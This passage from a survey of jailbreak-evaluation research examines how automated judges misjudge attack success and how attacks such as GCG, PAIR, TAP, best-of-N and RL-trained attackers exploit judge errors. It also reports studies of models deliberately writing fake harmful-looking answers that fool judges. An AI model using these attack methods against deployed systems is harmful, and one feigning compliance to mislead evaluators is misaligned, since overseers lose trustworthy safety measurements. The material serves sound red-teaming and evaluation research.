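Several of these studies use the *HarmBench* classifier, so its error rates can be compared across collections. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) had human experts review 200 responses to see which were really harmful. The next table compares their result with two others. Some of the rates are calculated from published counts.

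| Human-labelled collection | Harmful by human standard | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 45% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 16% |
| Mei and colleagues | 45% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 36% |
| Wan and colleagues | 5% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.6% |

A judge's precision usually falls when harmful responses are rare, but the first two collections have the same share of them. The difference in precision must therefore come from the responses or the labelling standard, and probably comes from both. Mei and colleagues wrote or adapted the requests behind half of their sample to bring out errors that existing judges miss, and their experts labelled a response harmful only if its content would help an attacker.

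In the collection from Wan and colleagues, GCG usually failed, so most of the responses were refusals. The classifier rejects these easily, which explains the tiny false-positive rate. A low rate on refusals is little evidence of how a judge handles responses that look like compliance, which an attack loop produces more often as it improves. The low recall has a different cause, since 14 of the 16 harmful Llama 3 responses that the classifier missed were answers to misinformation requests, such as writing fake news.

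### What the false positives look like

Mei and colleagues sort failed jailbreaks that are mistaken for successes into four kinds: responses that contradict the request, drift off topic, contain factual errors or make no sense. Other studies add vague responses and fictional ones.

A vague response, like most of the Scots Gaelic answers, takes up the request but gives no workable detail. For example, a target might describe the features of a fanciful machine without giving a design that anyone could build. *AutoDAN* (2023), a paper on an automated attack, lists vague responses among those its labellers found hard to classify. The target doesn't refuse, but it isn't clear how much detail a response needs before it counts as harmful.

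*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes stories that the *HarmBench* classifier flagged as harmful even though they contained nothing a reader could use in reality. The paper adds that fictional responses often do contain harmful parts. If a character in a story reads out a complete sponge cake recipe, the reader has the recipe, so a judge can't treat all fiction as harmless.

An off-topic response may contain forbidden content that the attacker didn't request, much like a biscuit recipe given to someone who asked for a sponge cake recipe. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that a response with harmful content isn't a successful jailbreak if it strays far from the question. Some judges can't detect that a response is off-topic. For example, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's moderation tool the response without the request.

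Some responses that judges flag as harmful have no usable content. Mei and colleagues report that when GCG fills a prompt with garbled text, targets sometimes reply with repetitive or illogical text. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, some flagged responses only asked the user clarifying questions. Judges can also flag refusals. Wan and colleagues found 34 Llama 3 responses that the moderation tool flagged but the human labeller did not, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. Most were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons, and the tool seems to have reacted to the subject. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) also finds that judges based on language models have trouble rating irrelevant or useless responses.

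### Fluent but false

A judge can catch most of these errors by reading carefully. False answers are harder to catch because that requires knowledge of the subject. Instructions to bake the sponge at 80°C are on topic, specific and coherent, and only someone who knows about baking will see that they won't work.

Mei and colleagues built an evaluator for such cases, called BabyBLUE. It runs the *HarmBench* classifier first, then applies further checks, chosen to suit the request, only to the responses classified as harmful. These test whether the text is coherent, whether it uses the details in the request and whether any code runs in a sandbox. For technical subjects, another language model compares the response with reference answers from human experts. On the 200 reviewed responses, BabyBLUE reduced the false positives from 40 to 11 and lost only two of the 70 true positives. It can't recover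 harmful responses that the classifier missed. The test may also overstate BabyBLUE's accuracy, because half the responses came from the set that Mei and colleagues wrote for it.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied answers that models get wrong on purpose, unlike the false answers above, which were mistakes. They first gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply, with examples of each. Some models often chose to pretend, while others, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did. A model's choice was not reliably related to its capability.

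Panfilov and colleagues next instructed the models to write responses that looked harmful but were deliberately flawed. They removed refusals and gave the remaining responses to eight judges. All eight, including the StrongREJECT rubric with GPT-5-mini, mistook flawed responses for harmful ones. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best of the eight, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to its tendency to miss harm in general.

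Few people could check whether these answers were really useless, so Panfilov and colleagues used mathematics problems, whose answers are easier to check. They took problems that a model could solve, reworded them to sound harmful and told the model to fake its answers. They then tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, could tell deliberate errors from honest answers. The probes worked well on the larger models. They also marked over 99% of the fake harmful responses from three open models as dishonest, compared with less than 5% of ordinary responses.

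Faking can also mislead an attack. In a small test with 50 requests, Panfilov and colleagues ran GCG against a model told to fake. The attack soon obtained responses that the *HarmBench* classifier counted as harmful, but the probe marked 96% of them as fake. The models in both the judge tests and this attack were told to fake, so the results show what models can do but not how often they fake under a real jailbreak. No one can yet say how much faking inflates published ASRs.

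### Where labellers draw the line

If a judge flags the salted sponge cake, labellers who look for willingness to comply will agree, but Mei and colleagues, who look for usable instructions, would call it a false positive. The first standard suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal training held up, and the second suits someone estimating the danger to the public. Deliberate fakes complicate the first standard because the text looks willing although the model has, in effect, declined.

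Wan and colleagues use a rule that depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, it is enough that the target agrees and gives steps, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. For fake news or insults, the content must be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes and labelled fiction don't count. *AI Security Leaderboard* excludes generic and hedged answers, as well as answers to an unrelated harmful task. Two labellers using that rule agreed well on the fifth of the sample they both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

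Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluations lacked criteria specific to each request.

The choice of judge can change which target looks safer. Wan and colleagues' human labels gave GCG a success rate of 4.2% on requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% on requests to Llama 3, which is no clear difference. The *HarmBench* classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and the moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier's gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but researchers who used only one of these judges could have named the wrong model as more robust. The cut-off also affects the success rate.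 One judge's ratings from 1 to 5 gave a rate of 4.6% when a 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Even with a written rule, some responses are harder to label than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which audited judges with 6,642 human-verified labels, found that ambiguity varies a lot between jailbreak scenarios. Labels also depend on what the labeller knows. Wan and colleagues used labels from the paper's first author alone, and treat them as a reference point, not as ground truth. They note that a labeller who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. If the judge accepts the same claim, their shared mistake will count as agreement.

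## What search and sampling attacks find when a judge picks the winners

When an attack uses a judge's scores, they affect which responses it collects. The judge's error rates on a fixed set of responses may therefore not apply to the attack's responses. How much the rates change depends partly on how the attack uses the scores.

### How four attacks use the score

Best-of-N sampling uses the judge only to pick a winner from the responses to many slightly altered versions of a request. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking", which introduced the attack, reports a check of the responses its classifier had flagged, and these included the harmless stories and clarifying questions described above.

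In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model receives the target's last response and the judge's rating of it, then rewrites the prompt, repeating until a rating is high enough. If the judge gives a vague baking essay a middling score, the attacker will probably ask for more of the same. If the judge gives the essay full marks, the search stops and the tester records a success, even though a few more attempts might have produced a real recipe. In the StrongREJECT comparison, PAIR's judge prompt tended to overrate responses.

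TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR's single line of rewriting into a tree. It writes several variations of each prompt, drops the off-topic ones, and sends the rest to the target. It keeps only the highest-rated for the next round, so low scores matter as well as high ones. If the judge gives half of a real recipe 0.2 and three vague essays 0.5, TAP may discard the only branch that was making progress.

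The REINFORCE objective of Geisler and colleagues uses the weights described earlier, each response's score minus the average of the others, to determine how the prompt changes. Suppose the target gives three refusals, which score 0, and one vague essay, which the judge wrongly scores at 0.8. The essay's weight is 0.8 and each refusal's is about −0.27, so the attack changes the prompt to make the essay more likely and the refusals less likely. If all four responses become vague essays scoring 0.8, every weight is zero, and the basic method gets no signal for moving the prompt towards a real recipe.

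### An audit of five attacks

These examples show how a judge's mistakes could mislead an attack, but not how often they do. Schwinn and colleagues tried to measure this with human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026). They drew 100 behaviours at random from the 400 in the *HarmBench* test set so that they could collect enough labels for each combination of attack and target. The four targets were Gemma 3 1B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, all with public weights. The researchers left out closed models, partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests.

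The five attacks were direct prompting (the plain request, sampled repeatedly), GCG, PAIR, best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, which adds the judge-based objective to GCG. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 responses. Labellers on Labelbox, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272. A manual review of 90 of these assignments found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful.

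Schwinn and colleagues then compared the 6,642 labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the *HarmBench* classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. To measure accuracy, they used a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each attack and target, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, at 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption.

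Judge accuracy varied by attack, and the pattern differed between targets. Direct prompting was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama 3.1 8B, where the *HarmBench* classifier was only 45% accurate. It was considerably easier to judge on the larger Gemma, where the same classifier was 58% accurate. Averaged over attacks, responses from the smaller targets were slightly harder to judge than those from the larger ones.

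Changing the judges' thresholds would not have helped much. The usual test is the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

The lowest value belongs to the attack that optimises a judge's score, but the samples may be too small for this to mean much. The balanced subset has only about 137 responses for each attack and target. If the AUROCs come from samples of that size, each has a standard error of about 0.05, so 0.48 doesn't clearly show that JailJudge did worse than chance. The 45% accuracy figure has a similar standard error, about four percentage points. The value of 0.64 is probably better than chance, though still poor.

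### What the selection of responses explains

The *HarmBench* classifier did far better on the 596 responses in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, where its error rates imply an accuracy of about 91% on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The audit's figures are much lower because its responses were harder to judge. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and the harmless responses that remained were all ones StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

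However, this selection can't by itself bring another judge's accuracy down to chance. Suppose a second judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of StrongREJECT's. On a set of responses that StrongREJECT flagged, half of them actually harmful, the second judge would still be right 87.5% of the time. If it made exactly the same mistakes as StrongREJECT, it would flag everything and be right 50% of the time. The audit's results are much closer to the second case, which suggests that judges tend to wrongly flag the same responses. A tester who optimises against one judge and checks the results with another may therefore remove few of the false positives.

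Different standards could also explain part of the result. The human labellers counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, but not an incomplete answer that subtly avoided the request. These can be hard to tell apart, and a judge that separates them differently will seem inaccurate on borderline responses.

The coin-flip comparison therefore applies to responses that StrongREJECT flagged. The same judges would look much more accurate over all the responses an attack produces, since nearly all of those responses are refusals. The higher figure wouldn't help a tester much, because the flagged responses determine the ASR.

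The selection also leaves recall unknown, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed as safe. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses and the judge flags 100, of which 22 are harmful. If 0.5% of the other 9,900 are also harmful, the judge has missed about 50, more than twice as many as it caught. Schwinn and colleagues skipped these responses because labelling them would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Their concern is reasonable, because even if a tester labelled 300 randomly chosen negatives and found nothing harmful, up to 1% of the negatives could still be harmful.

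### How many of the flagged responses were harmful

The preprint contradicts itself on how many of the labelled responses were harmful. It lists 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, so either the counts or the percentages must be swapped. The abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* in the ICML programme gives the same total, 6,642, but not the split.

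The preprint's description of the labels supports the counts. It says that the number of responses falls from level 1 (least harmful) to level 5 (most harmful). Levels 3 to 5 count as harmful. If each level has fewer responses than the one below it, those three levels contain less than 60% of the total, so the harmful share can't be 78%. An appendix describes the harmfulness of flagged responses at the start of optimisation as relatively high, which fits 78% better, but it gives no number. Most likely, 1,437 responses, or 22%, were harmful.

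On this reading, almost four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5 were false positives. The sample mixes attacks in unequal numbers, so the figure doesn't give the judge's precision for any one attack. It is still surprising, because the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had almost no average bias in its developers' own comparison with human ratings. The most common label in the audit was level 1, which the instructions define as an explicit refusal with an explanation, and refusals should score 0 under the StrongREJECT rubric. Perhaps the labellers also used level 1 for incoherent or off-topic responses, which have no level of their own, but the published labels can't show how many responses of each kind there were.

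The labellers rated compliance, so these false positives don't include wrong answers from a target that complied. If the labellers had required usable instructions, the share of harmful responses could only have been lower.

### Why the harm curve is flat

At every stage of the attack, the flat curve of human-rated harm described earlier covers only responses that passed StrongREJECT's filter. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the filter probably removed refusals from the early stages and so raised the curve's starting point.

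They take the flat curve as support for the idea, from earlier work by Beyer and colleagues, that attacks overcome a target's refusal without making its answers more harmful. This is plausible for GCG, which optimises only for an affirmative opening, not for a more harmful answer. But the data can't show whether refusals became rarer, because the filter removed them. The other average curves were also uninformative, since judge scores didn't consistently rise during optimisation and the responses didn't become easier to judge.

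The audit also lacks a clean comparison group. Its "no judge hacking" group includes PAIR, which uses judge feedback. Direct prompting isn't a clean baseline either, because it becomes best-of-N without the random prompt changes once a tester samples many responses and counts any flagged one as a success. GCG with a single response per behaviour comes closest to an attack without a judge, but the labellers saw its responses only if StrongREJECT had flagged them.

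### Two ways to correct the success rate

In one of the audit's comparisons, best-of-N had a higher ASR than direct prompting or GCG. After Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, best-of-N had the lowest. They conclude that much of best-of-N's apparent success came from false positives. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also recommends precision-corrected ASR.

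Multiplying by precision is the right correction when each successful behaviour has exactly one flagged response. If a behaviour has K flagged responses and each is harmful with probability p, the judge's precision, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For p = 0.2, this chance is 0.20 when K = 1 and 0.89 when K = 10. Averaging it over all behaviours, with those that have no flagged responses counted as 0, gives a second corrected ASR.

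The choice of correction can change which attack scores higher. Suppose best-of-N has an ASR of 90%, a precision of 20% and ten flagged responses per successful behaviour, while GCG has an ASR of 50%, a precision of 60% and one flagged response per successful behaviour. Multiplying ASR by precision gives 18% for best-of-N and 30% for GCG, while the second correction gives 80% and 30%. An attack that makes thousands of attempts is likely to collect many flagged responses, so multiplication lowers best-of-N's score more than the others', which may partly explain its fall to last place.

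The second correction has the opposite fault. It overestimates the chance of at least one harmful response because it assumes that flagged responses are independent. Ten flagged responses to the sponge cake request may be ten versions of one vague essay, and if the first is a false positive, the others probably are too. Even if the average precision is 20%, some behaviours will have mostly real successes and others mostly false ones. The next table shows the chance of at least one harmful response for three degrees of correlation between flagged responses to the same behaviour. The middle column assumes that precision varies between behaviours according to a beta distribution, a standard model for varying rates.

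| Flagged responses (K) | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

If the flagged responses to a behaviour are always all harmful or all harmless, extra ones don't raise the chance that at least one is harmful, and multiplying by precision is correct. Real attacks probably fall between the outer columns. PAIR, TAP and GCG-REINFORCE may be closer to the right-hand column, because each new prompt builds on earlier ones and can repeat whatever misled the judge.

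Schwinn and colleagues also plot how the chance of at least one real success grows with the number of flagged responses. For best-of-N, a single flagged response gave very little confidence that the attack had worked. They advise testers to collect several flagged responses per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

A tester with human labels can avoid both formulas by counting the behaviours with at least one response that a person has confirmed as harmful. If people have read only some of the flagged responses, the count is a minimum for the true ASR. It may be well below the true ASR if the judge also missed many harmful responses, which neither formula corrects for.

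### Comparing attacks that make different numbers of tries

A perfect judge wouldn't be enough to make these comparisons valid. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, much as doctors wouldn't compare a two-year survival rate under one treatment with a three-year rate under another.

The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is generation exploitation, a 2023 attack that varies the settings controlling how randomly the target chooses its words. Its developers reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. They had collected eight responses under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the best of the 392. GCG's figure came from one response to the last prompt it produced. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has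 a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using prompts from the 500 steps of its search.

In their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the winning response. In one, the final judge picked it. In the other, a separate scoring model picked it and the judge then gave a verdict, which lowered the ASR only modestly. This small drop may understate how much picking with the final judge inflates the ASR, because the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training on different samples of similar data and may well share mistakes.

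Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repeated sampling can achieve without a jailbreak. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 requests and about 50 tries each. The best reached an ASR of 88% on Llama 2 7B chat, and most were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to the same model 50 times each, and their judge flagged at least one response for 83% of the requests. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new attack whose reported result is the best of many tries should at least beat plain sampling with the same number of tries.

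Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, so the 83% does not measure danger. One was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answers to such questions raise the ASR of every attack in the comparison, including plain sampling.

Even when two attacks get the same number of tries, their ASRs may not be comparable, because the judge may make more mistakes on one than on the other. Suppose neither attack ever obtains a harmful response, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the responses to the first and 3% of the responses to the second. After 50 independent tries per behaviour, the first has an ASR of about 39% and the second about 78%. Attacks that add garbled text to a prompt may have this advantage, because they can lead targets to write nonsense that judges mistake for harm.

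A judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets each give a harmful response half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Its errors on the first are mostly missed harm, so the ASR is 46%. Its errors on the second are mostly false positives, so the ASR is 60%. In a real case they cite, a rule-based judge gave one jailbreak an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack.

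### When the judges agree

If one judge is unreliable, a tester might use several and trust the verdict when they agree. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a measure they call the Judge Concordance score. If p is the fraction of judges that call a response harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where the terms with logarithms count as zero if p is 0 or 1. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. The score measures only agreement, so it is 1 whether all four judges are right or all four are wrong.

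For several behaviours, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Their average scores also had no clear correlation with human ratings. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that ensembles can't make up for the failures of individual judges. But they tested four judges only on responses that a fifth had already flagged, so an ensemble might still help earlier, for instance by removing mistakes that only StrongREJECT makes.

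To help others study these shared failures, they released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. They checked that the difficulty carried over to new judges by leaving out each judge in turn and using the other three to choose the hard cases. Judges that were 51% to 59% accurate overall were only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

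Some of the 971 responses may be mislabelled, since when four judges disagree with a person, the person is sometimes wrong. If 5% of the labels in the balanced subset were wrong, about 137 responses would be mislabelled, and if all of them ended up in JudgeStressTest, they would make up 14% of it. A researcher who trains a judge to pass the test should check the labels first.

Schwinn and colleagues also released ReliableBench, a set of 41 of the original 100 behaviours on which judges do better. They describe it as having strong agreement between judges, but they chose the behaviours by the judges' average accuracy against human labels. Accuracy is the better criterion because the judges often agreed on a wrong answer. The judges' average accuracy on these behaviours was 70%.

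Part of that improvement probably comes from chance. Ranking 100 behaviours by measured accuracy and keeping the top 41 will keep some that scored well by luck. With about 27 balanced responses per behaviour, this selection could add roughly five to nine percentage points even if all the behaviours were equally hard to judge. Schwinn and colleagues found that the chosen behaviours were also easier to judge across different targets and attacks, but this check used the same labelled data. New labels for the same 41 behaviours would show how much of the improvement is real.

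## What attackers trained on a judge's score learn

A judge's mistake can spread further in training than in a search, because an attacker in training uses the same weights to write prompts for every behaviour. Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to essays on the history of sponge cake. A search that finds such an essay stops with one false success, whereas an attacker in training becomes more likely to ask for a history, and may soon ask for the history of biscuits and meringues too. If the judge also overrates those essays, each one reinforces the pattern.

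### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the training procedure makes prompts that scored well more likely and the others less likely. *Active Attacks* (2025) gives a typical objective. If π is the attacker, π₀ the model it started from and R(x) the average score of the responses to prompt x, training maximises

E[R(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), with x drawn from π.

The second term penalises KL divergence, the measure of distance that Gao and colleagues used for their over-optimisation curves. It keeps the prompts close to ordinary language, but it gives little protection against the judge's mistakes. In theory, the best attacker under this objective writes prompt x with a probability proportional to

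π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β).

Two prompts with the same score therefore keep the relative probabilities they had before training. Suppose every prompt scores either 0 or 1, and the untrained attacker is four times as likely to write a prompt that draws an overrated essay as one that draws a real recipe. Training makes both much more common, but the essay prompts stay four times as likely, so the ASR rises while the judge's precision stays at 20%. With graded scores, precision rises if real recipes score higher than the overrated essays and falls if they score lower. Actual training may not reach this optimum, because it can settle on the first prompts that work.

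Preference training uses the score less directly. Limbach and colleagues train their attacker on pairs of prompts with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which the score only decides which prompt in each pair the attacker learns to favour. The attacker therefore learns as much from a pair in which a vague essay outscores a refusal as from one in which a real recipe does.

### Early attackers trained by reinforcement

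Perez, Huang and colleagues trained an early attacker of this kind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). It wrote questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies before training and over 40% after training with the weakest KL penalty. But 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The researchers had added the penalty to prevent this kind of collapse. Stronger penalties kept the questions more varied but drew fewer offensive replies.

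Perez and colleagues used the reward −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker keeps gaining as the classifier becomes more certain. This reward has no upper limit, so it lacks the protection that Kwa and colleagues saw in bounded rewards. The same classifier produced the 40% figure, so any errors the attacker had learned to exploit would count as successes. Perez and colleagues warned that when a classifier produces many false positives, testers should treat its positives only as candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

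Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give two reasons for the collapse. The attacker can earn the reward by repeating a few prompts that work, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty encourages it to try new ones. They added a bonus for randomness and a reward for novelty, which is higher when a prompt shares few phrases with earlier prompts and differs from them in meaning. Against models that follow instructions, this increased the variety of the prompts and the share of responses that the classifier labelled toxic.

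They then attacked Llama 2 7B chat, which had produced no toxic responses in its developers' own test, and reported 196 prompts that produced toxic ones. The four example responses in the main text make that number hard to trust. A classifier gave them a 51% to 94% probability of being toxic, but most readers would just find them odd. One says that college football is not a real activity. Another, which scored 85%, says that a child can't do anything for a parent. All four thank the user and then object that the question makes no sense or asks for something impossible, so the classifier may be scoring one of Llama 2's stock replies as toxic.

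A novelty reward can't correct such an error because it compares prompts with earlier prompts. It would reward a hundred differently worded questions as new even if they all triggered the same mistake. Four examples aren't enough to estimate how many of the 196 are false positives, but Hong and colleagues selected these four to illustrate their result.

### What else goes into the reward

In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five attackers of this type on the same training code to compare their rewards fairly. The simplest follows Perez and colleagues and has no novelty reward. A second adds a reward for variety in the target's responses, and the other three reward novelty in the attacker's prompts. One of those three, Hong and colleagues' attacker, also earns a reward for prompts that a separate detector doesn't classify as gibberish. The other two treat gibberish as a constraint,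 with a penalty that grows when the attacker writes too much of it and shrinks once the attacker is back within the limit.

The constrained attackers generally did better than the unconstrained ones. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that training needs both a KL penalty and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But in their comparison, Hong and colleagues' attacker did about as well without the KL penalty, and did much worse only with neither. Some limit on how far the attacker can change seems to be necessary, but either the penalty or LoRA may be enough.

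None of these additions checks whether the judge is right. The gibberish detector scores only the attacker's prompt, the KL penalty compares the attacker with its starting model, and the variety rewards compare texts with one another. A fluent, original prompt does well on all of them even if it draws a harmless response that the judge scores too high. The evaluation can't reveal such errors either, because it reuses the toxicity scores recorded during training. GPT-2 was both attacker and target, so the results are weak evidence about models with refusal training.

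### Training against StrongREJECT

Limbach and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on a flawed score can still produce real harm. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), uses a diffusion language model as the attacker. This kind of model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in gradually instead of writing from left to right. In each cycle, the attacker writes prompts for 60 behaviours from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and trains by DPO on pairs ranked by the StrongREJECT judge. They set aside another 40 behaviours for testing.

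They considered reward errors when choosing the judge. Among the alternatives they tried, Aegis counted empty responses as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high scores to toxic gibberish from Circuit Breakers, a defended version of Llama 3 8B that often deflects harmful requests by becoming incoherent. Limbach and colleagues point out that such an error could grow from cycle to cycle, because each attacker supplies the training examples for the next. An attacker trained on Llama Guard's scores might have learned only to make Circuit Breakers produce gibberish.

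Training on StrongREJECT had the opposite effect. Incoherent responses nearly always scored low, and by the sixth cycle the attacker had largely stopped eliciting them. The attacker began as a model with no chat training and sometimes wrote empty or garbled prompts. Limbach and colleagues suspect that the first cycle partly taught it to write coherently, which would explain some of the improvement. Writing coherent prompts makes the attack stronger, but it is a different skill from getting a target to give more harmful answers.

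### The same attacks under a second judge

To check for judge hacking, Limbach and colleagues also scored the attacks with the *HarmBench* classifier, which they had not used in training. The table gives the ASR on the 40 held-out behaviours, with 512 attempts each and a cut-off of 0.8. The baseline is an earlier attack that uses the same diffusion model without the training, but with somewhat longer prompts. LAT and CAT are models trained to resist adversarial attacks. "Detector" means a separate model screens prompts and responses.

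| Target | StrongREJECT: baseline | StrongREJECT: IHO | *HarmBench*: baseline | *HarmBench*: IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with detector | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
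| LAT | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| CAT | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

On average, IHO beats the baseline by 33 percentage points under the in-loop judge and by 10 under the held-out judge. Limbach and colleagues conclude that the improvements persist on most targets. This is true of LAT and CAT, where the gains are similar under both judges. But on the two targets with a detector, the gain under *HarmBench* is only two behaviours out of 40.

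Some of the difference arises because the baseline had little room to improve on some models. On Llama 3 8B, it already succeeded on 88% of the behaviours according to the *HarmBench* classifier, and its rate was even higher on the two Qwen models without a detector. But on Circuit Breakers, the baseline's rate was only 50% according to the same classifier. IHO succeeded there on about 19 more behaviours than the baseline according to StrongREJECT, but on only four more according to *HarmBench*. A net gain of four could be chance, even if IHO also succeeded on every behaviour where the baseline did.

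ASR after 512 attempts is also a crude measure, because a behaviour with one success counts the same as a behaviour with 100. Limbach and colleagues therefore also report the expected success rate averaged over every cut-off and every number of attempts up to 512. On this measure the average gains under the two judges are much closer, at 0.18 for StrongREJECT and 0.13 for HarmBench. The score for Llama 3 8B rises from 0.71 to 0.81 under HarmBench even though its ASR is unchanged, so the trained attacker was getting high scores more often or in fewer attempts. Circuit Breakers is still the exception, with a gain of 0.22 under StrongREJECT and 0.05 under HarmBench.

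So if the attacker learned to exploit StrongREJECT anywhere, it was most likely on Circuit Breakers. But the *HarmBench* classifier could be wrong instead. If it wrongly flagged many of the baseline's responses as harmful, the baseline would look too strong and the gain too small. Even if the two judges agreed, both could be wrong, since the judges in Schwinn and colleagues' audit often made the same mistakes.

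The success rate also depends on the cut-off. If a StrongREJECT score of 0.5 counts as a success, IHO reaches an ASR of 100% on seven of the eight targets. One of them is Circuit Breakers with a detector, where the *HarmBench* classifier found successes on only 14 of the 40 behaviours. Two of the randomly chosen examples that Limbach and colleagues give suggest why the two judges differ. One behaviour asked for a poem in praise of an extremist party, and the target wrote about the resilience of an unnamed "party" without any extremist content. StrongREJECT gave the poem 0.40, which was high enough for the attacker's prompt to be used as a preferred example in training. The other response, to a macabre request, was mostly ordinary advice on trimming, seasoning and cooking meat. It scored 0.55, a success at the lower cut-off but not at 0.8.

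### What the human labels add

Limbach and colleagues also had one of the paper's authors label up to 100 responses that scored above 0.8 for each combination of attack and target. The labeller wasn't told which attack or defence had produced each response, which matters because an author has a stake in the outcome. The labeller did see the original behaviour, which helps prevent a good answer to an easier question from passing.

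The three targets were a Qwen model, Circuit Breakers and GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an API with an undisclosed content filter. Limbach and colleagues corrected each ASR using the previous section's formula based on the number of flagged responses per behaviour. The corrected rates were lower, especially on Circuit Breakers, but IHO stayed clearly ahead of the untrained baseline. On GLM, the uncorrected ASR over 128 attempts was 27.5% for the baseline, 85% for an attacker trained on GLM and 92.5% for one trained on Qwen. IHO's rate on GLM remained high after correction.

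The paper reports that judges can overestimate ASR by up to 213%, a figure that comes from the untrained baseline. On Circuit Breakers, the baseline had only 65 responses above the cut-off, so the labeller read them all. ASR was 0.367 based on StrongREJECT's scores and 0.117 based on human labels, which match 22 and 7 behaviours out of 60. Nobody had trained the baseline on StrongREJECT's scores, so the gap reflects the judge's ordinary errors, made worse by repeated sampling, rather than anything an attacker learned.

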